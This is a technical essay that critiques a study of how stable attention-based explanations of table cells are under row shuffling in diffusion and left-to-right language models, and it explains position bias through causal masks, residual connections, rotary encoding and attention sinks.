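LLaDA and ModernBERT have smaller spreads than Qwen3-VL-8B on all eight benchmarks, which is good evidence that the overall result doesn't come from a single benchmark. TabMWP's values are high partly because its tables are small, often with fewer than 15 cells.

Kwok and colleagues also describe the lack of difference between DiffuLLaMA and Qwen as consistent across all eight benchmarks, but the table shows that DiffuLLaMA's spread is smaller on five and larger on three. It is 31% smaller on TAT-QA and 24% larger on InfoTabs. With about 40 records per benchmark, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance, but these two differences are larger, at 0.033 and 0.042. DiffuLLaMA may really be more stable than Qwen on some kinds of table and less stable on others, with the differences cancelling out overall.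 The InfoTabs result is less trustworthy because its masks are doubtful.

The averages for DiffuLLaMA and Qwen are also inconsistent. DiffuLLaMA's overall mean spread is 0.007 higher than Qwen's (0.132 against 0.125), but its mean is slightly lower when the eight benchmarks are weighted equally (0.137 against 0.141). Unequal numbers of records can't explain the 0.007 gap, because with 319 records and at most 50 from each benchmark, the weighting that favours Qwen most would put DiffuLLaMA only about 0.003 higher. Either the overall and per-benchmark figures cover different sets of records, or one of them contains an error. This makes DiffuLLaMA and Qwen harder to compare, but LLaDA's and ModernBERT's advantages are too large for it to matter much.

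Kwok and colleagues also report AUROC inconsistently. They write in their appendix that DiffuLLaMA has a lower AUROC than the left-to-right model, but in their results it is higher, at 0.639 against 0.628. Most of that difference comes from MMQA and InfoTabs, two of the three benchmarks where DiffuLLaMA has the larger spread. On those two, its attention agrees better with the human marking on average but changes more when the rows move.

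### The missing comparison with LLaMA-2

Kwok and colleagues infer from DiffuLLaMA's result that "post-hoc diffusion adaptation alone is not sufficient" for stable attention. To test that claim, we need to know how stable the model was before its conversion, but they left the original model, LLaMA-2-7B, out of the shuffle test. They instead compared DiffuLLaMA with Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model from another company, with different training data and a different tokenizer.

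The published results are compatible with each of three hypothetical values for LLaMA-2-7B's median spread, and each value implies a different effect of conversion. If the spread is 0.18, conversion reduced it by about a third, and DiffuLLaMA merely matches Qwen because it started from a less stable model. If it is 0.12, conversion barely changed it, as Kwok and colleagues believe. If it is 0.09, conversion made the model's attention less stable.

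Left-to-right models differ from one another. Kwok and colleagues report a spread of 0.138 for the text-only Qwen3-8B and 0.123 for Qwen3-VL-8B. DiffuLLaMA's median spread is 11% lower than Qwen3-8B's, but they did not use Qwen3-8B as the baseline and give no paired test for it, so we don't know whether this difference is larger than chance. Two closely related models are also weak evidence of how much left-to-right models vary in general.

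Even a proper comparison with LLaMA-2-7B would test only one conversion. More training after the switch, or a different method, might have had a larger effect. Kwok and colleagues mostly write that DiffuLLaMA received further diffusion training, but one caption calls it "bidirectional only at inference". If the caption is right, the model might use later tokens badly because it never trained with access to them.

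The claim that bidirectional training causes stability has the same problem. The p-values are based on a sample of 319 records, which is appropriate for testing whether LLaDA is more stable than Qwen3-VL-8B on tables like these. But the claim is about kinds of model, and for that claim the sample is only four models. If training had no effect and the four models' spreads were ordered at random, LLaDA and ModernBERT would still have the two lowest spreads one time in six.

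### ModernBERT may be stable because its attention is diffuse

ModernBERT has the smallest spread, but its mean AUROC is only 0.569, not far above chance. Kwok and colleagues regard its stability as evidence that bidirectional training helps regardless of model size. I think the low AUROC could be a simpler explanation for the small spread.

Summing attention over tokens favours long cells, and a cell keeps its length when its row moves. Suppose a model spread its attention evenly over the tokens of the payroll table from the first section, where every name and department is one token and every salary is two. Each salary would then score twice as high as each name or department, in every row order. For the question about Bob's salary, the AUROC would be 0.61, with ties counted as half, and the spread would be zero. This model would beat ModernBERT on both measures even though it treats every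 token the same.

A preference for certain columns would have a similar effect, because Kwok and colleagues shuffled only the rows. A model that always favours the rightmost column can have a low spread even if it depends strongly on column position.

We don't know how evenly ModernBERT spreads its attention, so this is only a possible explanation. It would be easy to test by dividing each cell's score by its number of tokens, which would remove the advantage of longer cells, and by shuffling the columns, which would show whether some consistently get more attention. It would also help to test a left-to-right model of about the same size as ModernBERT. If its spread were equally small, size would be a more likely explanation than bidirectional training.

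Diffuse attention is less likely to explain LLaDA's result, because LLaDA has the highest mean AUROC as well as a small spread. TAT-QA is an exception. LLaDA's spread there is 0.040, its smallest on any benchmark and the smallest of the four models, but its AUROC is 0.544, its lowest on any benchmark and below Qwen's 0.583. So on these financial tables, LLaDA's attention is very stable but barely favours the relevant cells.

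The heat maps suggest why Qwen3-VL-8B is less stable. Kwok and colleagues describe its attention as tending to form "column gradients with positional decay", while LLaDA's tends to form bands along rows. Scores that rise or fall steadily down a column would shift between employees whenever the rows move. This description comes from a few selected examples. The shuffle test data already allow a better check, because the same cell appears in several different rows. Plotting the cell's score against its row number would show how much of the spread comes from position.

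### Evidence from other converted models

No independent repeat of the shuffle test seems to have appeared. Kwok and colleagues released part of their code with the paper but had yet to add other materials, including the relevance masks that a repeat would need. The closest related result is an example from Dong and colleagues, where reordering a table to cause an error cut attention to the correct competition's cell by more than a factor of four. They chose that order because it was harmful, so the example doesn't show how random shuffles affect attention.

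Some independent evidence supports the idea that converted models keep traits from their earlier training. Most of it comes from Dream, which its developers converted from a Qwen2.5 model. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compared the internal vectors of several models layer by layer. LLaDA's vectors reflected the text more globally and depended less on recent tokens, while Dream's kept the more local structure of a left-to-right model even after diffusion training. This fits Kwok and colleagues' explanation, but the comparison included only one converted model and one diffusion model trained from scratch.

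*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison with LLaMA-2 because it tested Dream-7B alongside Qwen2.5-7B and LLaDA-8B. The experiment varied the order of the output, for example by asking for the answer before the reasoning. Qwen's accuracy changed by 22 to 67% depending on the order. In one test, LLaDA's accuracy was about 55% in either order, while Qwen's was only about 23% when the answer came first. Dream's sensitivity to order was between the two. If the same were true of attention to shuffled tables, converting a left-to-right model would give part of the benefit of bidirectional training.

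A third comparison uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Diffusion models can fill in their output in any order, and *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared strict left-to-right order with more flexible orders. Dream solved 52.4% of the problems from left to right and 51.8% with the best flexible method, a difference of one problem. LLaDA improved from 41.5% to 45.7%. When the order was flexible, Dream also tended to fill in its output in a more left-to-right order than LLaDA.

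None of these studies measured attention to table cells. They make it plausible that DiffuLLaMA inherited some sensitivity to order from LLaMA-2, but we can't tell from them how much of its spread was inherited.

Other results suggest that bidirectional training alone doesn't make a model insensitive to order. TAPAS is a table model built on BERT, so it had bidirectional attention throughout its training. *TableFormer* (2022) tested several versions of it on SQA, a benchmark of linked questions about tables, with the rows and columns reordered. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 6.5%. The test measured answers rather than attention, and it shuffled columns as well as rows, but it shows that a bidirectional model can still depend on order. Diffusion models also show a position bias when they learn from examples in a prompt, as *Where to Place the Query?* (2026) describes.

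Simple retrieval tests may miss this kind of bias. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) cites a finding that LLaDA retrieves a planted piece of information with 100% accuracy when the text is no longer than the texts it was trained on. The paper therefore proposes a harder test for LLaDA and Dream, in which they must infer a rule from several relevant examples scattered among irrelevant ones. Questions that combine several table cells may be closer to this test than to simple retrieval.

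### Changing only the mask

The cleanest experiment would keep one model's weights fixed and change only the attention mask, but the result would be hard to interpret. For example, we could let each token in Qwen3-VL-8B attend to later ones and repeat the row shuffles. The model was trained with a causal mask, and removing it would give every layer inputs of a kind it never received in training. If the attention became unstable, the cause might be this mismatch rather than bidirectional attention itself.

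*PreDiff-LM* (2026) similarly argues that making all attention bidirectional when converting a left-to-right model to diffusion disturbs the way the model learned to process a prompt. It proposes a mixed mask in which prompt tokens still attend only to earlier prompt tokens, while the tokens being generated attend to the whole prompt and to each other. The study compares this mask with fully bidirectional attention in models with the same starting weights and training, which is the closest thing I know of to changing the mask alone. However, it evaluates the quality of the converted model, not the stability of its attention.

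The mixed mask also shows why "diffusion" and "bidirectional" are not interchangeable. A table is normally part of the prompt, so a diffusion model with this mask would process Alice's row without access to Bob's or Carla's, just as Qwen does, even though it generates its answer with bidirectional attention.

Another approach is to train otherwise similar models with different masks. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) compared models with a causal mask to models with no mask, using each of three positional encoding settings. Without positional encoding, the models with a causal mask developed a clear bias towards the first position compared with those without a mask. This is good evidence that a causal mask can create a position bias by itself. The effect also depended on the training data, because the models learned position biases from it. But this experiment measured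 which positions the models favoured, and didn't involve heat maps of tables.

For tables, a workable version would start with two copies of LLaMA-2-7B. Researchers would train both further on the same text for the same number of steps, one with a causal mask and the other with bidirectional attention, and run the shuffle test on both copies and the original. The difference between the copies would measure the effect of the mask, and their difference from the original would show the effect of the extra training. Testing whether attention has to be bidirectional from the start of training would also require training a pair of smaller models from scratch.

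### Larger models

None of the models in the shuffle test has more than about 8 billion parameters, and position bias seems to depend on model size. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found a pronounced bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Asking a model to reason step by step consistently reduced the bias. "Thinking" models, which produce long reasoning before they answer, were almost free of it, including DeepSeek-V3.2, a left-to-right model.

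Those results concern answers, and a model could give the same answer in every row order while its attention changes. Still, they make it risky to assume that a large left-to-right model would have a spread like Qwen3-VL-8B's. Outside researchers generally can't run the test on proprietary models, because the companies that sell access to them don't reveal attention weights, but they could run it on large open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2. In a thinking model, they would have to decide whether to measure attention at the start of the reasoning or just before the answer, when the model may already have copied much of the relevant information out of the table.

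## Why does attention depend on position?

Row order can affect a model's attention through the causal mask, the positional encoding, and preferences the model learned in training. All three can affect Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaDA and ModernBERT have no causal mask, but positional encodings and learned preferences can still affect their attention.

### Three rows through two causal layers

Suppose the payroll lists Alice, Bob and Carla in that order, followed by the question about Bob's salary. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each row as one token and the question as another, and leave out positional encoding. We also assume that in the first layer, every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to.

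After this layer, the vector at Alice's row still contains only Alice's row. The vector at Bob's row is half Alice's row and half Bob's, and the vector at Carla's row is one third of each.

In the second layer, the question's query meets these mixtures. Suppose it matches Bob's original row with a score of 3 and the other two rows with 0. The token at Bob's row is now only half Bob, so it scores 1.5. The token at Carla's row is one third Bob, so it scores 1. A softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention. Here are the shares for three row orders, counting only the attention that goes to the rows:

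| Row order | Alice | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carla | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Bob, Alice, Carla | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Alice, Carla, Bob | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Bob's row gets between 0.55 and 0.74 of the attention, depending on its position. The question's query is the same in all three orders, and this model has no positional encoding. The shares change only because the mask determines which rows mix into which.

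In the first order, Carla's row gets a third of the attention, even though the question isn't about her, because her token contains some of Bob's row. Someone reading the heat map would conclude that the model had used Carla's record. In a real model, each row has many tokens and the first layer doesn't spread its attention evenly, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

### Early tokens gain influence with depth

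In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu and colleagues analyse what happens over many layers. They treat the mask as a graph, with an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ if $i$ attends to $j$. In each layer, information moves along one arrow, and it can also stay where it is because every token attends to itself.

In two layers, Alice's row has four routes to the question. One passes through Bob's row, one passes through Carla's row, and two go straight to the question, in either the first layer or the second. Bob's row has three routes and Carla's has two. With ten layers, Alice's row has 220 routes, Bob's has 55 and Carla's has 10. In general, a token $d$ places before the question has $\binom{H-1+d}{d}$ routes through $H$ layers.

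If every layer divides its attention equally, the question's vector after two layers is 52% Alice's row, 27% Bob's, 15% Carla's and 6% the question itself. After ten layers, it is 99.7% Alice's row.

The main theorem generalises this to unequal attention. Let $\epsilon$ be a positive number that no permitted attention weight falls below. After $t$ further layers, the share of token $j$ in any later token's vector is at most

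$$C\,(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1. To see why, consider Carla's row, which is third. In every layer, each token from Carla's row onwards gives at least $2\epsilon$ of its attention to the first two positions. Those positions contain nothing from Carla's row and never will, because the mask stops them from attending to it. Her share therefore shrinks by at least a factor of $1-2\epsilon$ with each layer. Only the first token has no earlier positions to lose influence to, so its share approaches 1.

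The argument needs every permitted attention weight to be positive. A softmax guarantees this, since it can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero.

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on small attention-only models. Each input contained eight labeled items followed by a query, and the model had to give the label of the matching item. In the training data, the match was equally likely to be at any position. For the test, they placed identical items at two positions and changed which of the two had the correct label, so that content couldn't explain a bias toward either position. Deeper models were more biased toward earlier items, whichever positional encoding they used.

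These results concern influence accumulated over all layers, whereas the cell scores in the stress test come from attention weights in the last few layers. The two can differ a lot. In the equal-attention example, the question gives each row a weight of 0.25 in every layer and every row order. A heat map of those weights would be uniform and wouldn't change with row order, even though the first row contributes more than three times as much as the last after two layers. A low AUROC spread therefore doesn't rule out a strong position bias in the model.

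### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention despite having little relevant content. In left-to-right models, it is often the first token of the input. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises a common explanation. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a query that matches nothing well must still assign its attention to some tokens, and the first tokens are available to every later one.

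Wu and colleagues connect attention sinks to their graph. With a causal mask, only the first token can pass information to every other token, and sinks formed at that token in their small models. With a prefix mask, which lets every token attend to the first $K$ tokens, sinks formed on all $K$.

In most prompts, system text or formatting comes before the table, so the sink falls outside the table. This may be why system text and formatting got most of the attention in most of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, although Kwok and colleagues didn't test for sinks. A sink outside the table lowers the cells' scores without necessarily changing their ranking. If the table came first, the sink could fall on the first header cell and make its score misleadingly high.

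### Residual connections and the preference for both ends

In real models, the first token doesn't have all the influence, even with dozens of layers. Wu and colleagues left the reason as an open problem. Two theories from 2026 explain it with residual connections, which add each attention layer's output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so each token keeps part of its own content from layer to layer.

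Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe a layer with the matrix

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

Here $A^{(t)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $t$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged. The number $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the relative strength of attention in that layer. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the influence of each input token on each output position. Setting every $\lambda_t$ to 1 recovers the earlier theory.

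They prove that three forces act on the result, under an assumption about how attention patterns shift from one position to the next:

- The causal mask moves influence towards early tokens as layers accumulate.
- Stronger residual connections (a smaller $\lambda_t$) keep influence near the final token.
- A positional encoding that favours nearby tokens also moves influence towards the end.

We can add these forces to the two-layer payroll example one at a time. The second row of the table sets $\lambda$ to 0.5. The third keeps that value and also halves the attention weight with each step back, before the weights are scaled to sum to 1.

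| Influence on the answer | Alice (first) | Bob | Carla (last) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| With residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| With residual connections and distance decay | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Residual connections make the model favour both ends of the sequence, but the question is at the far end, not Carla's row, and influence still falls from the first of the three rows to the last. Only the preference for nearby tokens helps Carla's row. A left-to-right model could therefore favour either the first or the last row of a table, depending on which effect is stronger.

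Depth also affects this balance. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with a causal mask and distance decay but no residual connections, the most influential token after $t$ layers lies about $t/(e^m-1)$ places back, where $m$ is the strength of the decay. If each step back halves the weight, that is about 10 places after 10 layers and 30 after 30.

In the limit of infinitely many layers, Herasimchyk and colleagues find that later tokens keep some influence if the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ is finite, but the first token dominates if the sum is infinite. Any constant $\lambda$, however small, makes the sum infinite. Actual models have only a few dozen layers, so the first token's influence depends on how much mixing has accumulated by the last layer.

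### An untrained model already favours both ends

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the preference for a model with random weights. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, as in the payroll example. For a long input, let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With $H$ layers and no residual connections, the influence at $x$ is

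$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, this is $\ln(1/x)$. The first third of the input then has 70% of the influence, the middle third 24% and the last third 6%.

Adding residual connections with a constant attention strength $\alpha$ turns this into a weighted mixture. Information can move by attention in $r$ of the $H$ layers and stay in place in the others, and each value of $r$ has the weight

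$$w_r = \binom{H}{r}\,\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}$$

The influence at $x$ is then

$$w_0\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} w_r\,\rho_r(x)$$

The first term is a spike on the final token and represents information that stays there through every layer. In the sum, $\rho_r$ is the earlier formula with $r$ layers in place of $H$. With two layers and $\alpha = 0.5$, a quarter of the influence is in the spike, half is spread evenly, and the remaining quarter is weighted towards early tokens. No term of the sum increases with $x$, so among the positions before the final token, later ones never have more influence than earlier ones. This agrees with the payroll example, where the last row had the least influence of the three until we added distance decay.

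The size of the spike depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 24 layers and $\alpha = 0.5$, the spike holds less than a ten-millionth of the influence. For it to hold 10%, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.09.

To test the formula, Chowdhury measured influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with inputs of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.99. The profile was almost the same with and without the model's positional encoding, again with a correlation of 0.99.

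A trained version of the model kept the overall preference for both ends, but with sharp local peaks. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, with no separators, the peaks appeared at the boundaries between excerpts. The experiment didn't include tables, but a table also has boundaries, at the line break after each row, so a trained model could favour certain cells within each row as well as certain rows.

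### How well the theory predicts trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They estimated $\lambda_t$ for each layer by comparing the size of the attention output with the size of the vector it was added to. They separately measured each input token's actual influence by calculating how much a tiny change to that token would alter the probability of the predicted next token.

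The reported error is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average error was 0.62 of the text's length with attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5, and 0.09 with the estimated values. In a text of 256 tokens, 0.62 is about 159 tokens and 0.09 is about 23. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, the text-only counterpart of the left-to-right model in the stress test, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.09.

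The researchers also strengthened or weakened the attention output in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether influence would shift towards the start or the end. This is better evidence than the match between profiles, because it tests what happens when residual mixing changes.

Chowdhury objects that a theory using values from trained models can't fully separate the effects of architecture and training. This is fair for the models with rotary encoding, including the Qwen models, because Herasimchyk and colleagues had to keep attention patterns averaged over many texts, which include whatever the model had learned on average. For the models with a simple distance penalty, however, they removed all content from the attention calculation and kept only the mask and the penalty.

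Neither theory shows that every left-to-right model must favour both ends. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) analyses the same components and finds that the preference needs further conditions. For example, the advantage of early tokens appears only if effects from different inputs and layers don't cancel out. Measured biases also vary between models: *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that some lean towards the start and others strongly favour the end.

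### Rotary positional encoding

Most current language models use rotary positional encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by $\theta$ per token, its contribution to the match score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

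$$\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\big(\phi-(i-j)\theta\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. The contribution depends on the distance $i-j$ and not on the absolute positions.

Each pair turns at its own speed. In a common version, the fastest turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. If a shuffle moves Bob's salary from 10 to 13 tokens before the question, and the two arrows start out aligned, the cosine for the fastest pair changes from −0.84 to 0.91. For the slowest pair, it is almost exactly 1 at both distances and still 0.98 at 2,048 tokens, the longest input in the stress test.

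RoPE makes position available to attention, but training determines how much each head uses it. A head that relies on slowly rotating pairs of dimensions can match content with little regard to distance, while a head that relies on faster pairs can pick out particular positions.

### Positional and symbolic heads

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas et al., 2025) defines two ways a head can respond to a reordering. On a given input, a head is positional if its attention stays at the same places when the items move, and symbolic if its attention follows the items. Positional heads are invariant and symbolic heads are equivariant, in the terms of the earlier section on measurement. We want explanations to come from symbolic heads.

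The definitions apply to the match scores before the softmax, and they assume that only the order of the vectors entering the head changes, not the vectors themselves. In a causal model, shuffling the rows changes the vectors too, so even a perfectly symbolic head in a late layer could give Bob's row a different weight after a shuffle.

A head can be both positional and symbolic only if its attention is uniform. Suppose Alice's row is first with a match score of 0 and Bob's is second with a score of 2, and we swap them. If the head is positional, the second place keeps its score of 2, so Alice's row now has a score of 2. If the head is symbolic, Alice's row keeps its score of 0. Both can hold only if the two original scores were equal. The same argument applies to every pair of items, so all the scores must be equal.

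The full theorem also covers heads that are only approximately positional and symbolic:

$$\text{Var}(\lambda) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the match scores of all tokens before the query (not the mixing strength from earlier). $D_{\text{pos}}$ is the average squared change in the score at each position over all reorderings, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ is the average squared change in the score of each item. If both are small, the scores can't differ much.

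This strengthens the concern about ModernBERT in the previous section. Diffuse attention is trivially equivariant because it gives every token a similar weight, so a stability score can't distinguish a diffuse head from one that follows the evidence.

### Scores on Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2

Urrutia and colleagues measured the two behaviours by giving models a list of 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", similar to a table with two columns, followed by a question about one person. They swapped pairs of statements and compared a head's average attention to the two positions before and after each swap. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the pair of attention values before the swap and the pair after it, matched by position. The symbolic score is the same similarity with the values matched by statement instead. They gave more weight to swaps that could move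 more attention.

Suppose a head gives two statements average weights of 0.08 and 0.02, and the weights follow the statements when they swap. Its symbolic score for that swap is 1 and its positional score is 0.47. If the weights were 0.05 and 0.04, the positional score would be 0.98, because swapping nearly equal weights changes little. A high score of either kind therefore means little unless the other score is low.

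In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 208 heads, early layers had mostly positional heads and late layers had more symbolic ones. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, as expected from the theorem. Four other models (Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion) had mostly symbolic heads when the question was about the first statement. The study reports the scores only in plots, so the models can't be compared exactly.

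The balance also depended on which statement the question was about. In Gemma-2, symbolic scores were higher when it was about the first statement, but positional scores gradually overtook them as the relevant statement moved towards the end of the list. So "positional" and "symbolic" describe how a head behaves on a particular input, rather than fixed types of head.

The scores were closely related to rotation speed. Slow pairs mostly behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs positionally. The fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which fits the theorem because their attention was close to uniform.

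Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models, each with a single head and a single rotation speed, to test whether speed causes the behaviour. Returning the symbol at a given position required faster rotation, while returning the number attached to a given symbol required slow rotation or none. At the wrong speed, accuracy fell most for answers in the middle of the input on the position task, and for answers at the ends on the symbol task.

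Reading a table requires both abilities. The model has to find Bob's row by its content, wherever the row is, and then the salary by its position within the row. In another of their tasks, the model had to find the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, which also requires both content and position. A head with two rotation speeds could do this, but a head with one couldn't. So removing position from attention altogether can't be the aim, at least while the model receives the table as a plain string.

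### Averaging over heads mixes the two kinds

The cell scores in the stress test are averages over all heads in the last four layers. If some of those heads are positional and others symbolic, the average is neither invariant nor equivariant. In an invented example with one head of each kind, the positional head gives 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to the first, second and third rows, and the symbolic head always gives Bob the highest score.

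| Row order | Head | Alice | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carla | Positional | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| | Symbolic | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| | **Average** | **0.040** | **0.045** | **0.015** |
| Carla, Alice, Bob | Positional | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| | Symbolic | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| | **Average** | **0.025** | **0.035** | **0.040** |

Bob has the highest average in the first order and Carla in the second. Neither head's behavior changed between the two orders, and the symbolic head found the right row each time. From the average alone, we might wrongly conclude that the model failed to find Bob's row in the second order.

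This suggests another explanation for Qwen3-VL-8B's large spread. Some of its heads may follow the evidence reliably while others add a position pattern. If its layers resemble Gemma-2's, using only the last four would already exclude the most positional layers, but nobody seems to have published positional and symbolic scores for Qwen3-VL-8B. Calculating these scores and the AUROC spread for each head would test this explanation.

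### What bidirectional attention removes and what it leaves

Without a causal mask, every row can attend to every other row, and all rows have the same number of routes to the answer. In the equal-attention example, all three rows would have the same influence in every order. A bidirectional model with no positional encoding could not detect row order.

Models that read text need a positional encoding, however, so their attention still depends partly on position. Suppose attention weights again halve with each step back from the question. In a single layer, Carla's row then gets four times the weight of Alice's. A causal mask doesn't change this, because the question can attend to all the rows with or without one.

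Training can also create a position bias in models without a causal mask. Wu and colleagues compared models with and without the mask, using training data in which the matching item was always first or last. Models without the mask learned to favour both ends if they had a positional encoding, either RoPE or the older sine and cosine encoding. In further runs with other training data, accuracy was lowest in the middle only when the data was biased towards both ends.

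Studies have found position biases in bidirectional encoders (models such as BERT that turn a text into vectors). *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) cites a finding that changes at the start of a text affect its vector more than identical changes in the middle or at the end. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) attributes this kind of bias to truncation. Training software usually cuts off the end of a text that is too long, so the model processes early positions more often than late ones.

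The best evidence for the role of training data comes from *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), because it used ModernBERT-base, the same encoder as the stress test. The study trained the encoder to match questions with documents and varied where the relevant passage tended to appear. The trained models favoured whichever positions had been common in their training data, and models trained on evenly distributed positions were more balanced. This held for all four methods of condensing a document into one vector.

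These experiments show that ModernBERT can acquire a position bias in either direction without a causal mask, although they measured document matching rather than attention to table cells. Its small AUROC spread may therefore depend on its training data and could change with further training. Bidirectional models also differ in the direction of their bias. On one task in *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), explanations of BERT's predictions were biased towards late sentences.

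### Moving sinks in diffusion models

Diffusion language models also have attention sinks, but *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that these often shift from one round of generation to the next. They tend to fall on tokens with a particular meaning or structural role, which might include punctuation, rather than at a fixed position. Blocking attention to them did little harm, whereas removing sinks from a left-to-right model can severely damage its output.

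Sinks that follow content would help keep explanations stable under reordering, because they would move with the rows. Sinks that shift between rounds are a problem for any explanation taken from a single round. If a separator or line break inside the table became a sink in one round but not the next, and the method counted it as part of a cell, that cell's score could change sharply even if the rows stayed in the same order. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) suggests that moving sinks may also make generation less stable, and proposes giving the model a dedicated sink token.

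A useful control for LLaDA would be to keep the table in one order and compare its cell scores between rounds. If the scores varied as much as they do between row orders, the measured spread would be weak evidence that position matters. The sink studies don't settle whether it does, because they recorded where sinks form, not whether the model favours the first or last item in a list.

### The order of the training text

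Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, changed the order of the training text while keeping the architecture and causal mask the same. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, covering three model sizes, three sets of starting weights and three text orders (forwards, backwards and consistently scrambled).

In theory, the order shouldn't affect how well a model can predict the text as a whole. The probability of a sentence is the same whether we multiply the probabilities of its words from first to last, from last to first, or in any other fixed order. A model that had learned the true probabilities would therefore have the same perplexity in every order. (Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better.)

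The forward and backward models came close to this. Their perplexities on individual texts had a correlation above 0.99, although the forward models were slightly better and their advantage grew with model size. The scrambled models were much worse at every size.

The attention patterns differed in a similar way. Forward and backward models attended relatively strongly to adjacent tokens and to the most distant ones. In the scrambled models, attention generally declined with distance in most layers and was more spread out, especially in the early and middle layers. All the models had the same mask, so the mask alone can't explain the difference.

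The preference for the most distant tokens may partly be an attention sink. The greatest distances occur only between tokens at the end of the input and those at the start, where Luo and colleagues had placed a special marker. They found similar preferences when they tested ready-made models, including Llama-2, on general text.

DiffuLLaMA was converted from LLaMA-2 and could have kept learned preferences of this kind. Comparing the positional and symbolic scores of the two models' heads would show how much of LLaMA-2's pattern remains.

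## What does permutation invariance guarantee about an explanation?

If row order cannot affect any step of a model's computation, each row gets the same attention weights wherever it is in the table, so an attention-based explanation stays the same when the rows are reordered. Ordinary language models don't have this property, but researchers have modified some of them to have it, and several models built for tables have it by design. The property guarantees only that the explanation is stable, and the attention may still be on the wrong cells.

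### What reordering does to the attention matrix

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) proves this kind of stability for a modified language model. The same proof steps work for a simpler case, an attention layer with no mask or positional encoding.

The token vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$. Reordering the tokens means multiplying $X$ by a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Its transpose $P^T$ undoes the reordering, so $P^TP$ is the identity matrix.

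The layer first computes the match scores between all pairs of tokens, $Z = XW_Q(XW_K)^T/\sqrt{d}$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the learned query and key matrices. With the reordered input, the scores are

$$PXW_Q(PXW_K)^T/\sqrt{d} = P\left(XW_QW_K^TX^T/\sqrt{d}\right)P^T = PZP^T$$

Multiplying by $P$ on the left reorders the rows of $Z$, and multiplying by $P^T$ on the right reorders its columns in the same way. The softmax works on each row separately, and the sum in its denominator doesn't depend on the order of the terms. The attention matrix $A$ therefore becomes $PAP^T$.

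Finally, the layer mixes the value vectors, using the value matrix $W_V$:

$$(PAP^T)(PX)W_V = PAXW_V$$

The attention output is the original output with its rows reordered. The rest of the transformer layer processes each token separately, so it preserves the reordering. The next layer then receives the same vectors in a new order, and the same argument applies to it and every later layer.

Here is an invented attention matrix for three tokens, first in the order Alice, Bob, Carla and then in the order Carla, Alice, Bob:

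$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \qquad PAP^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

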